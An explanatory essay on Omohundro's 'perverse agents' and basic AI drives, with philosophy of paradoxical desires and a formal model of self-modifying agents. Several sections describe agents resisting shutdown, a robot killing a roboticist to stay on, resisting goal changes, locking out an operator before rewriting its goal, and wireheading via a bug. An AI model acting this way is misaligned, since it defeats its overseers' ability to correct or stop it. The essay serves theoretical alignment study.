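# Perverse agents: self-defeating goals and why theories of bounded rationality set them aside

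## Where the term "perverse agent" comes from

A perverse agent, in the theory of rational agents, is a system whose goal or fixed belief works against its own goals, existence, resources or accuracy. The term goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has argued since 2007 that intelligent systems with very different goals will behave alike in certain respects. He used it in the chapter *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), which appeared in the volume that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited as *Singularity Hypotheses*. His examples take up a single sentence:

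- agents whose goal is to have a different goal
- agents that aim at their own destruction
- agents that want to run through whatever resources they have
- agents that want their beliefs about the world to be false
- agents that are certain of a mistaken physics

The list ends in "etc.", so he meant it to be open. In the next sentence he sets all such agents aside, writing that their behaviour is likely to be "quite unpredictable" and "isn't relevant for understanding practical technological systems." His reason, given just before the list, is that biological systems evolved to survive and replicate, and people build technological systems for particular purposes.

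He says nothing more about perverse agents. He puts "perverse" in quotation marks, does not define it, and works through none of the five cases. We need the surrounding theory to understand why he mentions these agents at all and what he stood to lose by keeping them in.

### Agents, utility functions and priors

In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to what it wants and believes. "Wants" doesn't imply feelings, and Omohundro applies the theory to animals, corporations and political groups as readily as to machines. A utility function represents the agent's wants by giving each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A prior represents the agent's initial beliefs as the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. The agent revises these probabilities as evidence comes in.

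To decide what to do, the agent considers each action open to it. It multiplies the utility of every outcome that might follow by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to o if it takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o. A rational agent, in the economists' sense that Omohundro adopts, takes the action with the highest sum.

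A chess robot might have a utility function that counts the games it wins. It can stay at the local club and win three games for certain, or travel to a tournament where it would win ten games if admitted and none if turned away. It puts the chance that the organisers will admit a machine at 40 per cent, so the tournament has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The club has an expected utility of 3, so the robot travels. If it put the chance at 20 per cent, the tournament's expected utility would be 2, and the robot would stay at the club even though its goal was the same.

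The example shows that goals and beliefs play separate roles, a point that Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, called one of the key things in the model. Four of his five perverse agents have something odd in the utility function. The agent that is sure of the wrong physics may want ordinary things, but its prior is odd.

### The chess robot and the basic drives

Omohundro uses the chess robot mainly to show how much follows from a harmless goal. Winning chess games is the robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Any goal it pursues because it helps with winning is an instrumental goal. Omohundro claims that some instrumental goals follow from nearly every final goal. He calls these the basic drives: surviving, keeping one's goals, gaining resources and using them efficiently.

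The robot's drive to survive follows from its goal of winning games. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games over its working life but sees a 10 per cent chance that a roboticist will unplug it tomorrow. An unplugged robot wins nothing, so the risk lowers its expected wins by 100, and any action that removes the risk is worth taking if it sacrifices fewer than 100 games. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid being unplugged even though nobody programmed it to fear this. Its utility function also gives no weight to harm to the roboticist. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) concludes that if the roboticist persists, the robot acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently.

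The robot has a similar reason to keep its goals. Suppose the owner wants to alter it so that it also cares about checkers, and the altered robot would split its time and win 500 games of each. The altered robot would be content with that, but the present robot faces the decision, and its utility function counts only chess wins. The change would reduce those from 1,000 to 500, so the robot resists it.

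The value of resources and efficiency needs less argument. A chess-playing agent can play better with more computing power, or with money to buy chess books and tutoring. Developing a faster search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game. Very little of this is specific to chess, since almost any goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy, and an agent with more of these can usually do more towards its goal.

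The words "almost" and "usually" matter here, and Omohundro allowed for exceptions from the start. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper that made the argument widely known, defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." He told the Summit audience the same year that agents will follow the drives unless there is an explicit payoff for not doing so. A perverse goal supplies such a payoff. If the robot's utility function assigns 1 to every future in which it is off and 0 to every other future, the same decision method that made it guard its plug now makes it pull the plug out.

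### Why the theory needs an exclusion

The drives follow most cleanly for an agent that actually computes expected utilities, but no physical system can do much of that, because it requires looking ahead over whole sequences of actions and observations. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, Omohundro estimates that choosing one action by the straightforward method takes around N × S^N × A^N steps, where N is the number of moments at which the agent acts, S is the number of possible observations at each moment, and A is the number of possible actions. With ten possible observations, ten possible actions and twenty moments, that comes to 2 × 10^41 steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need several hundred thousand times the age of the universe to finish.

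Real systems therefore fall short of full rationality, so a theory of them has to cover systems that are, strictly speaking, irrational. Systems can be irrational in endless ways. The chapter introduces perverse agents here because Omohundro wants to study only the irrationality that comes from having too little time or memory, and he needs a reason to ignore the rest. He keeps bounded rational systems, which are "as rational as possible" given their computational limits. Sometimes acting rationally takes hardly any computation. He imagines a world that is a single line, with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right. An agent that always steps left, without sensing or reasoning, does as well there as an ideal reasoner would.

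Omohundro's claim that the drives apply to bounded rational systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones depends on excluding perverse agents. He points to insects that expertly avoid predators even though their responses are fixed in advance. The claim would fail if the theory admitted every system that falls short of full rationality, because an insect that sought its own destruction would fly towards the predator.

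Omohundro already had an argument for expecting irrationality to disappear, but it does not cover most of the cases on his list. The argument starts from circular preferences. His example in the 2007 talk is a man who would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than in Berkeley. The man keeps driving in a circle, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Rivals can exploit such a flaw, and where they do, natural selection tends to remove it. A machine able to inspect its own design would repair it before anyone noticed. But an agent that wants to use up its resources need not have circular preferences. In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined exploitation as an agent's loss of resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". By its own values, this agent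 benefits whenever its resources shrink, so inspecting its own design would give it no reason to change.

So it is odd that the list appears under the heading of irrationality. The formula for expected utility does not restrict what U may reward, so an agent that values its own destruction can maximise expected utility without any error of reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this a general principle, the orthogonality thesis. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, no argument from rationality alone will rule out four of Omohundro's five agents. The agent with the wrong physics is a harder case, because it depends on what one demands of a prior. To rule out the other four, Omohundro needs a premise about where agents come from.

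He supplies that premise when he says that organisms evolved to survive and replicate and that people build machines for purposes. He then makes it precise by defining a rationally-shaped system as the limited system that a fully rational designer, or a process standing in for one, would choose for its own ends.

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach disagreed in a reply that follows the chapter in Eden and colleagues' volume. They asked how rational it is possible to be, and remarked that if squirrels are rational utility maximisers in some environments, those environments do not include roads. They suspected that "as rational as possible" might mean no more than having the simple rules of thumb that happen to serve an organism well. On that reading, they wrote, Omohundro's thesis predicts nothing and allows everything. They were attacking his account of how intelligence evolves and did not discuss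 perverse agents, but their objection is relevant to such agents because "as rational as possible" is supposed to separate the irrational systems worth studying from the rest. If the phrase is loose, it is hard to say which group a given badly behaved system belongs to.

### From "odd cases" to "perverse" goals

Omohundro's interest in exceptions began with the drive to keep one's goals. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, he writes that "almost all systems" protect their utility functions and that he will discuss "some exceptional systems" that will want to modify theirs. In the March 2008 talk he listed three: a system whose utility function rewards its own replacement, a system for which storing the whole function takes too many resources, and a system that adds a desire for revenge in order to deter attackers. He called them "these odd cases" and moved on. He said the first was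 "probably not the sort of system we want to design."

The 2012 chapter discusses expensive storage and revenge under self-protection, as things an otherwise ordinary system might do under pressure. In place of the utility function that rewards its own replacement, the chapter has an agent with the goal of changing its goal. This agent comes first in the list of perverse agents, alongside others that have nothing to do with altering a utility function. Omohundro seems to have taken the strangest of his odd cases, seen that he could construct similar exceptions to the other drives, and grouped them all under one word. This is a reconstruction, since he does not describe the step.

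Omohundro's 2013 post describes the exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals as "a few rare and artificial situations". By January 2016, he was writing for readers who rejected the drives altogether. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls people standing up at his lectures to shout that economics doesn't describe intelligence. He answers with the chess robot example: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are off, then you should try to stay on. He says the same logic applies to almost any simple goal. He concedes that his papers describe some "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, for which the drives do not hold, but says these "aren't relevant for most real systems."

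The wording and strength of the claim change over these eight years. In 2008 Omohundro doubted only that designers would want such a system. In 2012 the claim was that the behaviour of perverse systems "isn't relevant" to understanding practical technology, with no qualification. In 2016 it was that perverse goals are irrelevant for *most* real systems, which leaves room for some in which they matter. The 2016 post does not mention the charge of unpredictability, which was prominent in 2012.

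The article on the drives in the LessWrong Wiki, an encyclopedia attached to an online forum about rationality, lists similar exceptions in a short section headed "Pathological Cases". They include a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. The article describes such cases as "rarer" but, like Omohundro, does not estimate how rare they are.

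Omohundro gives three reasons for setting perverse agents aside. He holds that their behaviour is unpredictable. He also considers them unrepresentative, so that leaving them out does not change what is true of agents in general. Finally, he argues that design and evolution do not produce them, because designers want their machines to do a job and natural selection favours whatever survives and replicates. This third claim is his main support for the second, so both are weaker if engineers or natural selection do sometimes produce such agents.

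Being unpredictable is different from being rare, and it is a serious charge in this theory. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where Omohundro first set out the drives, opens by asking whether the behaviour of self-improving systems will be predictable, and the drives were a large part of his answer. But an agent can be extremely rare and still do just what anyone who knew its utility function would expect. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro said that to predict a rational agent, one should look for the actions that most increase its expected utility, and he attached no condition about what the utility function rewards.

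## What is perverse about a goal

A goal can be called "perverse" for several reasons that are easy to confuse. It may be about the agent that has it, achieving it may end the goal or the agent, or pursuing it may make it harder to achieve. Only the last kind of goal is strictly self-defeating. Most of Omohundro's examples are about the agent itself, and some would end the goal or the agent, but hardly any are strictly self-defeating.

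A goal is self-referential if it concerns the agent's own goals, beliefs, resources or existence. There is nothing wrong with such a goal in itself. People want to live to ninety, to know more history, or to lose their taste for cigarettes. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would also have a self-referential goal, and it would guard against being unplugged at least as carefully as the chess robot does.

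A goal is self-extinguishing if achieving it ends the goal or the agent. Many ordinary goals leave the agent nothing to do once it has achieved them, but they are not self-extinguishing. A robot that wants to win one particular game still has its utility function after winning, and the function still ranks futures in which it won above those in which it lost. An agent that wants a different goal has a different utility function once it succeeds, and an agent that wants to destroy itself has none. A goal can be self-extinguishing without mentioning the agent. For example, a guided missile's goal concerns only its target, but the missile destroys itself by hitting it.

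A goal is strictly self-defeating if pursuing it makes it less likely or impossible to achieve. Someone who lies awake straining to fall asleep has such a goal, but an agent that wants to destroy itself does not. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of ceasing to exist today if it does nothing, and a 95 per cent chance if it tries to destroy itself. Pursuing the goal makes success 95 times as likely. The agent will not exist afterwards, but a utility function ranks outcomes whether or not the agent witnesses them. People who make wills, for example, have goals for what happens after their death, and those goals are often achieved.

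### Parfit on self-defeat

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of self-defeat in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he discussed theories of what people ought to do or have reason to do. His main example is the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. In the theory of agents, the utility function takes the place of that aim.

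A theory is directly self-defeating for an individual if it is certain that following it successfully will make him do worse at his own aim than he would have done otherwise. Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory cannot be self-defeating in this way, because following it successfully means doing whichever possible act is best for oneself. If another act would have been better, the person did not follow the theory successfully. The same argument applies to any utility function, whether it rewards destruction or chess wins, because if an action leads to the highest utility available, no other available action would have led to a higher one.

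Parfit extends the argument to a whole series of acts because the Self-interest Theory gives a person the same aim at every time. An agent that wants to change its goal does not meet this condition, because once it has a new goal, its later actions serve that goal and may undo what the old goal called for. In this respect the agent is like two people with different aims, and Parfit holds that a theory can be directly self-defeating for people collectively.

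His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which interrogators separately question two people about the same crime. If both confess, each gets ten years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Confessing saves each prisoner two years whatever the other does. So two prisoners who each successfully pursue a shorter sentence get ten years instead of two, although neither has a perverse goal.

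A goal is indirectly self-defeating if a person achieves it less well because he tries to achieve it, or because he is disposed always to pursue it. In one of Parfit's cases, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises to pay the only other driver a large reward once the driver has taken him home. But he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He also cannot lie convincingly, so the driver sees that he would break his promise and leaves him there for the night. The driver would have taken him home if he had been disposed to keep his promises.

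Parfit denies that such cases refute the Self-interest Theory. The theory implies that the man should make himself trustworthy if he can, because that would be better for him. It does not imply that he should always be self-interested. Parfit also claims that indirect self-defeat need not count against a moral theory, but *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes this. In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz thinks indirect self-defeat can also be an objection to hedonism as an account of well-being, because desiring nothing but pleasure for its own sake can prevent a person from getting it.

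The man stranded in the desert has an ordinary goal and still has good reason to change his motives, so exceptions to the drive to keep one's goals do not require a perverse goal. A perverse goal also does not have to be self-defeating in any of Parfit's senses. Among Omohundro's examples, only the agent that wants to be wrong comes close to indirect self-defeat. It has to know something about what is true and what would change its mind in order to make its beliefs false, so pursuing its goal gives it accurate beliefs that it does not want.

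### The paradox of desire

Parfit's argument about direct self-defeat assumes there is a fact about which outcome best achieves the aim. For some self-referential desires, there seems to be no such fact. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), Heathwood imagines a person whose only desire, D, is that none of his desires come true.

Suppose D comes true. Then none of his desires come true, and D is one of them, so D does not come true. Suppose instead that D does not come true. D is his only desire, so none of his desires come true. But that is what he wanted, so D does come true. D therefore comes true if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction.

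The contradiction depends on what else the person wants. If he also wanted a cup of tea and got one, D would fail without contradiction, but if he did not get the tea, the contradiction would return.

A year earlier, Fred Feldman had published a related puzzle for the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. On that view, someone who wants to be badly off can turn out to be badly off if and only if he is not. Heathwood replies that everyone faces the paradox, since D produces it without any theory of what makes a life go well. He mentions two ways out without choosing between them. If desiring something is partly a matter of how one would act given one's beliefs, perhaps nobody can have just one desire. Or perhaps the contradiction itself shows that nobody can have D, even if it seems that someone could.

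*Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) gives a reason to think D is impossible. On one account of desire, to want something is to be disposed to bring about some possible worlds rather than others, so a desire sorts worlds into wanted and unwanted. D cannot sort them consistently. A person might pay a hypnotist to implant D and sincerely but mistakenly believe that the treatment had worked. The same reply is natural in the theory of agents, because a utility function has to give each outcome one number, and a rule that gives an outcome 1 if and only if it gives that outcome 0 cannot do this.

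Skow is less happy with this reply when the desire is to be badly off. He imagines a philosophically informed man in a bar, full of self-loathing, who says he wants to be badly off. Skow thinks it takes some straining to tell the man that he does not want this. He prefers to say that desires can be satisfied by degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction.

In his example, a man's other desires put his welfare at −6, and he also wants, with intensity 10, to be badly off. If this desire can only succeed or fail, success raises his welfare to 4, so that he is not badly off after all. Failure lowers it to −16, so that he is. Now let his welfare W range from −20 to 20, and let the desire come true to degree −W/20. Then

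W = −6 + 10 × (−W/20)

and the solution is W = −4. The desire comes true to degree 0.2, which adds 2 points and still leaves him badly off. By the same method, D comes true to degree zero. The price is that nobody can have a desire to be badly off that comes wholly true whenever welfare is negative and not at all otherwise. Skow accepts that price.

Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, considers several other ways to defend the theories that Feldman's puzzle threatens, and finds that none fully succeeds. One is to disregard desires about desires, but a smoker who wants to lose the desire to smoke, and then does, seems better off for getting what she wanted. Another is to rule out desires about one's life as a whole. Bradley answers with a person who lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday he wants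 Tuesday to have gone well. If a day goes well just when that day's desire comes true, Tuesday goes well if and only if it does not. An agent whose goals change over time could face the same problem.

According to Skow, Bradley also objects to declaring a desire impossible merely because one's theory of welfare cannot handle it. That objection has less force against D, because the contradiction in D does not come from a theory of welfare.

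*Paradoxical Desires* (Jerzak, 2018) gives a two-person version. Mal most wants Ben not to get what he most wants, and Ben most wants Mal to get what she most wants. If Mal gets her wish, Ben does not get his. But his wish was that she get hers, so she does not get it. If Mal does not get her wish, Ben gets his, so she does get hers.

Jerzak argues that we cannot escape the paradox by denying that Mal has such a desire. She swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications. If he wants ice cream, she gets in the way, and she would do the same if he wanted macaroons instead. Only a desire about his desires explains all this. Jerzak also rejects the view that each desire is possible but the two cannot exist together, because then Ben could remove Mal's desire just by coming to wish her well, without changing anything about her. He concludes that it is indeterminate who gets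 their wish. To allow this, he gives up part of classical logic, including the rule that a statement must be false if assuming it leads to a contradiction.

Mal is a harder case than D for the theory of agents because her goal ranks outcomes until Ben forms his own goal. This difficulty is limited, though, because anyone who knows what Mal wants can still predict what she will do when Ben reaches for an ice cream.

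None of Omohundro's examples, as he words them, has this structure. The agent that wants to be wrong comes closest. Bradley points out that someone who believes most of his beliefs are false may hold a belief that is true if and only if it is false. An agent that wanted all its beliefs to be false, and came to believe they were, could be in this position. But Omohundro's agent wants only to be wrong "about the world", and if that excludes beliefs about its own beliefs, the contradiction does not arise.

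### Häggström's objection to the theory of AI goals

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström raises self-referential contradictions as an objection to the theory of AI goals that combines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with Omohundro's basic drives. He also tests the theory against an argument from physics by Max Tegmark, moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts), and the messiness of human motivation.

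Goals that refer to the agent itself can be counterexamples to both parts of the theory. A highly intelligent machine whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible will not stay highly intelligent if it is good at getting what it wants. The orthogonality thesis therefore fails for this goal if it requires the combination of goal and intelligence to last. An agent that wants a different goal has no reason to protect its current one, which violates the rule about instrumental goals. Neither example shows that the theory fails for goals about things outside the agent, such as chess or money.

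Häggström calls the theory the only framework currently available for predicting the goals of AI systems, and says the value of his paper is to show the theory's "tentative nature" and the need for further scrutiny. He bases this on all four challenges, so self-reference is only part of his case. The podcast interview *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) discusses self-referential final goals and incoherent goals as separate problems. They are separate because a goal can be about the agent and still be coherent.

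### Irrational agents and harmful agents

Coherence is also what distinguishes perverse agents from irrational ones. Omohundro's driver, with his circular preferences over three cities, cannot have a utility function. It would have to satisfy

U(San Francisco) > U(Palo Alto)

U(Berkeley) > U(San Francisco)

U(Palo Alto) > U(Berkeley)

and these together imply that U(Palo Alto) is greater than itself.

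Suppose each leg of the trip uses two litres of petrol, and the driver would rather keep his petrol than lose it. After one lap he is back in Palo Alto with six litres less, which is worse by his own standards, even though he preferred every move he made. If moving on matters more to him than a dollar, a toll collector can also charge him a dollar a leg until his money runs out.

An agent whose utility is the number of litres it has burned could drive the same lap and gain six units of utility. An onlooker could not tell the two apart by watching them drive, but could by offering each a more fuel-efficient engine. The driver with circular preferences would accept it, and the agent that wants to burn fuel would refuse. The person whose only desire is D is like the driver, because his desire also leads to a contradiction and so does not rank outcomes.

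Agents with harmful goals are a different case. Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), a set of slides by Omohundro, lists six kinds of harmful utility function. The sloppy and simplistic kinds do harm through bad design or unintended consequences. A greedy agent wants to control all matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), and a destructive agent wants to use up all free energy quickly. A murderous agent wants to destroy all other agents, and a sadistic agent wants to thwart their goals.

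The greedy, murderous and sadistic agents have the usual basic drives and harm others. A perverse agent may harm no one else, or only its owner, who loses a machine. The destructive agent belongs to both groups because it aims to use up all free energy, including its own.

### A defect of belief

For the agent with the wrong physics, the defect lies in the prior, and the important word in Omohundro's description is "sure". Compare an agent that merely thinks the wrong physics very likely. It gives a false theory a probability of 99 per cent and the true theory 1 per cent. It then sees an experimental result that had a probability of 0.99 if the true theory holds and 0.01 if the false one does. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability of the true theory becomes

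(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5

A second result of the same kind raises it to 0.99. But an agent that is sure of the false theory initially gives the true one a probability of zero. The numerator is then zero after every experiment, so the agent never learns.

Parfit mentions failures of this sort only to set them aside. His example is a man who steals whenever he believes he will get away with it, but is often wrong. The man does badly by his own interests, but Parfit blames his incompetence rather than his aim. Similarly, if an agent's bridges fall down because it used the wrong physics, there was nothing wrong with wanting bridges. How much harm a mistaken theory does depends on the error. Engineers build sound bridges with Newton's physics, which is strictly false.

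The agent that wants to be wrong succeeds when it believes something false. If it managed to make itself certain of a false theory of physics, it would share that belief with the agent that is sure of the wrong physics, but the two would still want different things.

The table classifies the five examples, taking each goal in its simplest form.

| Example | Where the oddity lies | Self-referential | Self-extinguishing | Strictly self-defeating |
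|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a different goal | Goal | Yes | Yes: the goal ends | No |
| Wants to destroy itself | Goal | Yes | Yes: the agent ends | No |
| Wants to use up its resources | Goal | Yes | Only if the agent cannot exist without them | No |
| Wants to be wrong about the world | Goal | Yes | No | Partly: pursuing it takes some accurate beliefs |
| Is sure of the wrong physics | Belief | No | No | No, but the belief can frustrate ordinary goals |

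## Agents that want to change their own goals

Omohundro's chess robot resists being changed to like checkers because it judges the change by its current utility function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Totschnig, states the general argument that an entity that cares only about maximising its utility function will never take an action if it can foresee that the action would alter that function.

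Some agents want to change their own goals. In March 2008, Omohundro listed three exceptions to the claim that agents never do. The first is an agent whose utility function measures the total future time for which the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero.

### The zero-utility agent over ten steps

Suppose the agent will run for ten steps and can rewrite its stored function at any of them. The simplest replacement is Z, a function that gives every outcome the value zero. If the agent installs Z at the start, all ten steps count, and the original function scores this future 10, the highest possible score. If it installs Z after four steps, the score is 6.

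If the agent never rewrites its function, it stores the original throughout, and Omohundro's wording leads to a contradiction like the one in Heathwood's desire D. If the original function has the value zero, all ten steps count, so its value should be 10. If it has any other value, no step counts, so its value should be zero. The contradiction disappears if the agent stores Z for at least one step. We can also avoid it by counting only the steps on which the agent stores Z. Never rewriting then scores 0, and the other scores stay the same.

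If an operator notices the change after three steps, restores the old function and locks it, the agent scores only 3 by rewriting at once. It scores 8 if it first spends two steps shutting the operator out and then installs Z, because eight steps remain. Any delay of less than seven steps would score more than 3. If the operator steps in with probability p, rewriting at once has an expected utility of 10 − 7p, which falls below 8 when p is more than 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

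So the agent does have a drive to preserve a goal, but it is the goal the agent is about to adopt. It has to take precautions before the switch, because once Z is in place, it values every future at zero. That includes the future in which the operator restores the old function, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

Until then it has the other basic drives. A fire that destroyed its memory at step five would end the count, so the agent has a reason to protect its hardware and to gather the resources this takes. It even has a reason to resist most changes to its goal. For example, it would resist being given the goal of winning at chess, because time spent with that goal would add nothing to its score.

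The first agent on Omohundro's 2012 list wants a different goal, and any different goal will do. If it wants to have some other goal for as long as possible, Z is a poor choice because an agent with Z will not defend it. Winning at chess is a better choice because an agent with that goal will try to stop the operator from restoring the original one. The best plan for an agent that wants to be rid of its goal may therefore be to become an ordinary agent with all the basic drives.

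### Ordinary goals that recommend a change

Omohundro's two other exceptions involve agents with ordinary goals. One arises because storing a utility function can take up a lot of memory. Suppose a robot that plays chess and checkers is short of memory, and much of its utility function consists of detailed preferences about checkers. It is about to move to a club where hardly anyone plays checkers. Deleting those preferences would free enough memory to win 20 more games of chess, but if the robot later needed them, the loss would be equivalent to 500 games. If the chance of needing them is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 5 games, so the robot should delete them. If the chance is above 4 per cent, it should keep them. Omohundro thought such cases unlikely.

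He found the case of revenge more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by attacking an agent, and the agent would lose 50. If the agent hit back, it would lose another 20 and the rival would lose 30. Hitting back after the attack would only add to the agent's losses. An agent that cares only about its losses therefore won't do it, and the rival attacks because it knows this.

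But suppose the agent adds a term to its utility function that makes revenge worth 25 to it, and shows the rival the new function. It would now hit back, because revenge is worth more to it than the 20 it would lose by retaliating. The rival foresees a net loss of 20 and stays away. Measured by the agent's original function, the change has saved it 50.

The plan depends on the rival believing what it sees. If the rival attacks anyway, the agent loses 50 in the attack and another 20 in taking the revenge it now wants. The change is worth making if the chance that the rival attacks anyway is below 50/70, or about 71 per cent. Parfit's stranded driver has the same kind of reason to become trustworthy.

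An agent can also gain in bargaining by changing its goal. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of a resource and both get nothing if they disagree. If neither changes its goal, they split the resource equally. If one changes its goal so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than 70, and proves this to the other, the other does better to accept 30 than to refuse. If both make this change, they cannot agree and both get nothing. An agent that thinks the other has changed with probability r expects 70(1 − r) if it changes too, and 50(1 − r) + 30r if it doesn't. Changing is better only if r is less than 0.4.

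An agent can benefit from changing its goals for revenge or bargaining only if others can see at least part of its utility function and their behaviour affects it. An agent much stronger than everyone around it has little to gain from such changes.

A series of goal changes can take an agent far from its original goal, because it judges each change by the goal it has at the time. Suppose a robot that cares only about chess forms an alliance with one that cares only about checkers, and both agree to value the two games equally. Each year they play 500 games of each. They then meet a powerful third robot that loves checkers and hates chess. It offers them 1,500 games of checkers a year if they adopt its values and give up chess. Under their shared goal, 1,500 games are better than 1,000, so they accept. Under the first robot's original goal, the outcome is as bad as it could be. The first robot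 could have prevented this by including in its first change a heavy penalty for any later change it would have rejected under its original goal.

None of these agents is perverse. The robot that deletes its preferences about checkers would keep them if someone gave it more memory. The agent that acquires a taste for revenge would rather bluff convincingly, which would deter attackers without committing it to revenge that leaves it worse off. These agents change their goals as a means to what they already want, and would stop if they found a means with fewer drawbacks. The zero-utility agent, however, wants the change for its own sake, so nothing else can substitute for it.

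### Three ways of evaluating a change

Omohundro argued informally that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for the conditions under which it fails.

In their model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, like a move in chess. The other selects the agent's utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. The agent then receives a percept, its next observation. A parallel version of the model lets the agent select its next policy, the rule that determines its action given everything that has happened so far.

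A utility function in this model gives each step a value between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the values, discounting later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. It can change itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but Everitt and colleagues want to show that an agent can have this power without misusing it, and a less capable agent has fewer opportunities for misuse.

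They distinguish three kinds of agent by how each evaluates an action at step t:

Hedonistic: Q = E[u_{t+1}(h) + γ V(h, π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[u_t(h) + γ V_t(h, π)]

Realistic: Q = E[u_t(h) + γ V_t(h, π_{t+1})]

Q is the value of the action, E is the expected value, and h is the history up to and including this step. The agent's current utility function is u_t, and u_{t+1} is the one it selects for the next step. Its current policy is π, and π_{t+1} is the policy it will have after the action. V is the value of everything that follows. V_t scores all of it with the current utility function, while plain V scores each later step with the function the agent has selected by then.

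The difference matters in their example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for making legal moves and winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Let γ be 0.9, so that a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step while it tries to win, and 0.1 once it no longer cares. Keeping the chess goal is then worth 6 to all three agents, but they assign different values to typing the command.

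| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Keep the goal | Type the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either; the result is the same | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent gives every future step a score of 1, because that is what its new function will return. The ignorant agent scores the future by chess rewards but assumes it will go on playing as before, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic agent foresees that it will stop trying. It counts 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for each later one, which comes to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, and does not use the bug.

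Theorem 14 in the paper shows that the hedonistic agent's choice does not depend on these numbers. No utility function can give a step more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always selects the constant utility function 1 reaches this maximum, whatever it does in the world. Another theorem shows that an ignorant agent sees no difference between changing itself and not changing itself, so it may do either and can damage itself by accident.

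The hedonistic agent closely resembles Omohundro's zero-utility agent. Both care about the value their stored function will have, but the hedonistic agent wants it to be 1 and Omohundro's agent wants it to be 0. Omohundro had to write a strange utility function to get this behaviour, whereas the hedonistic chess agent's function rewards only chess. Its problem comes from how it adds up its future scores.

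This weakens Omohundro's reason for ignoring such agents, which was that people build machines for purposes. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build hedonistic or ignorant agents. They also argue that agents built to maximise the utility of each moment as it comes have an incentive to modify themselves, and they include reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, in this group. In their example, a designer who wants a chess player builds an agent that has a reason to stop caring about chess. But their model assumes that the agent already knows what its changes will do, so the result doesn't show how often real designers make this mistake.

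### What the proof of goal preservation leaves out

Theorem 16 concerns realistic agents whose initial policy is the best one by their original utility function. At every later step, such an agent's current policy will choose an action that is just as good, by the original function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen. The agent may change itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster, but it will not make changes that cause it to serve the original goal less well.

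The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the policy at step t chooses the best action according to the original utility function. That action includes the choice of the next policy. If the next policy would choose a worse action after some percept, the agent would lose expected utility, because its beliefs give every percept a nonzero probability. It could have avoided this loss by choosing its initial policy instead, so its action at step t would not have been the best one. This contradicts the assumption, so the next policy must also choose the best action.

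Bill Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy makes no changes to the agent, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this holds even for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, including one that breaks ties arbitrarily. It applies only to situations the agent reaches, since a policy may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

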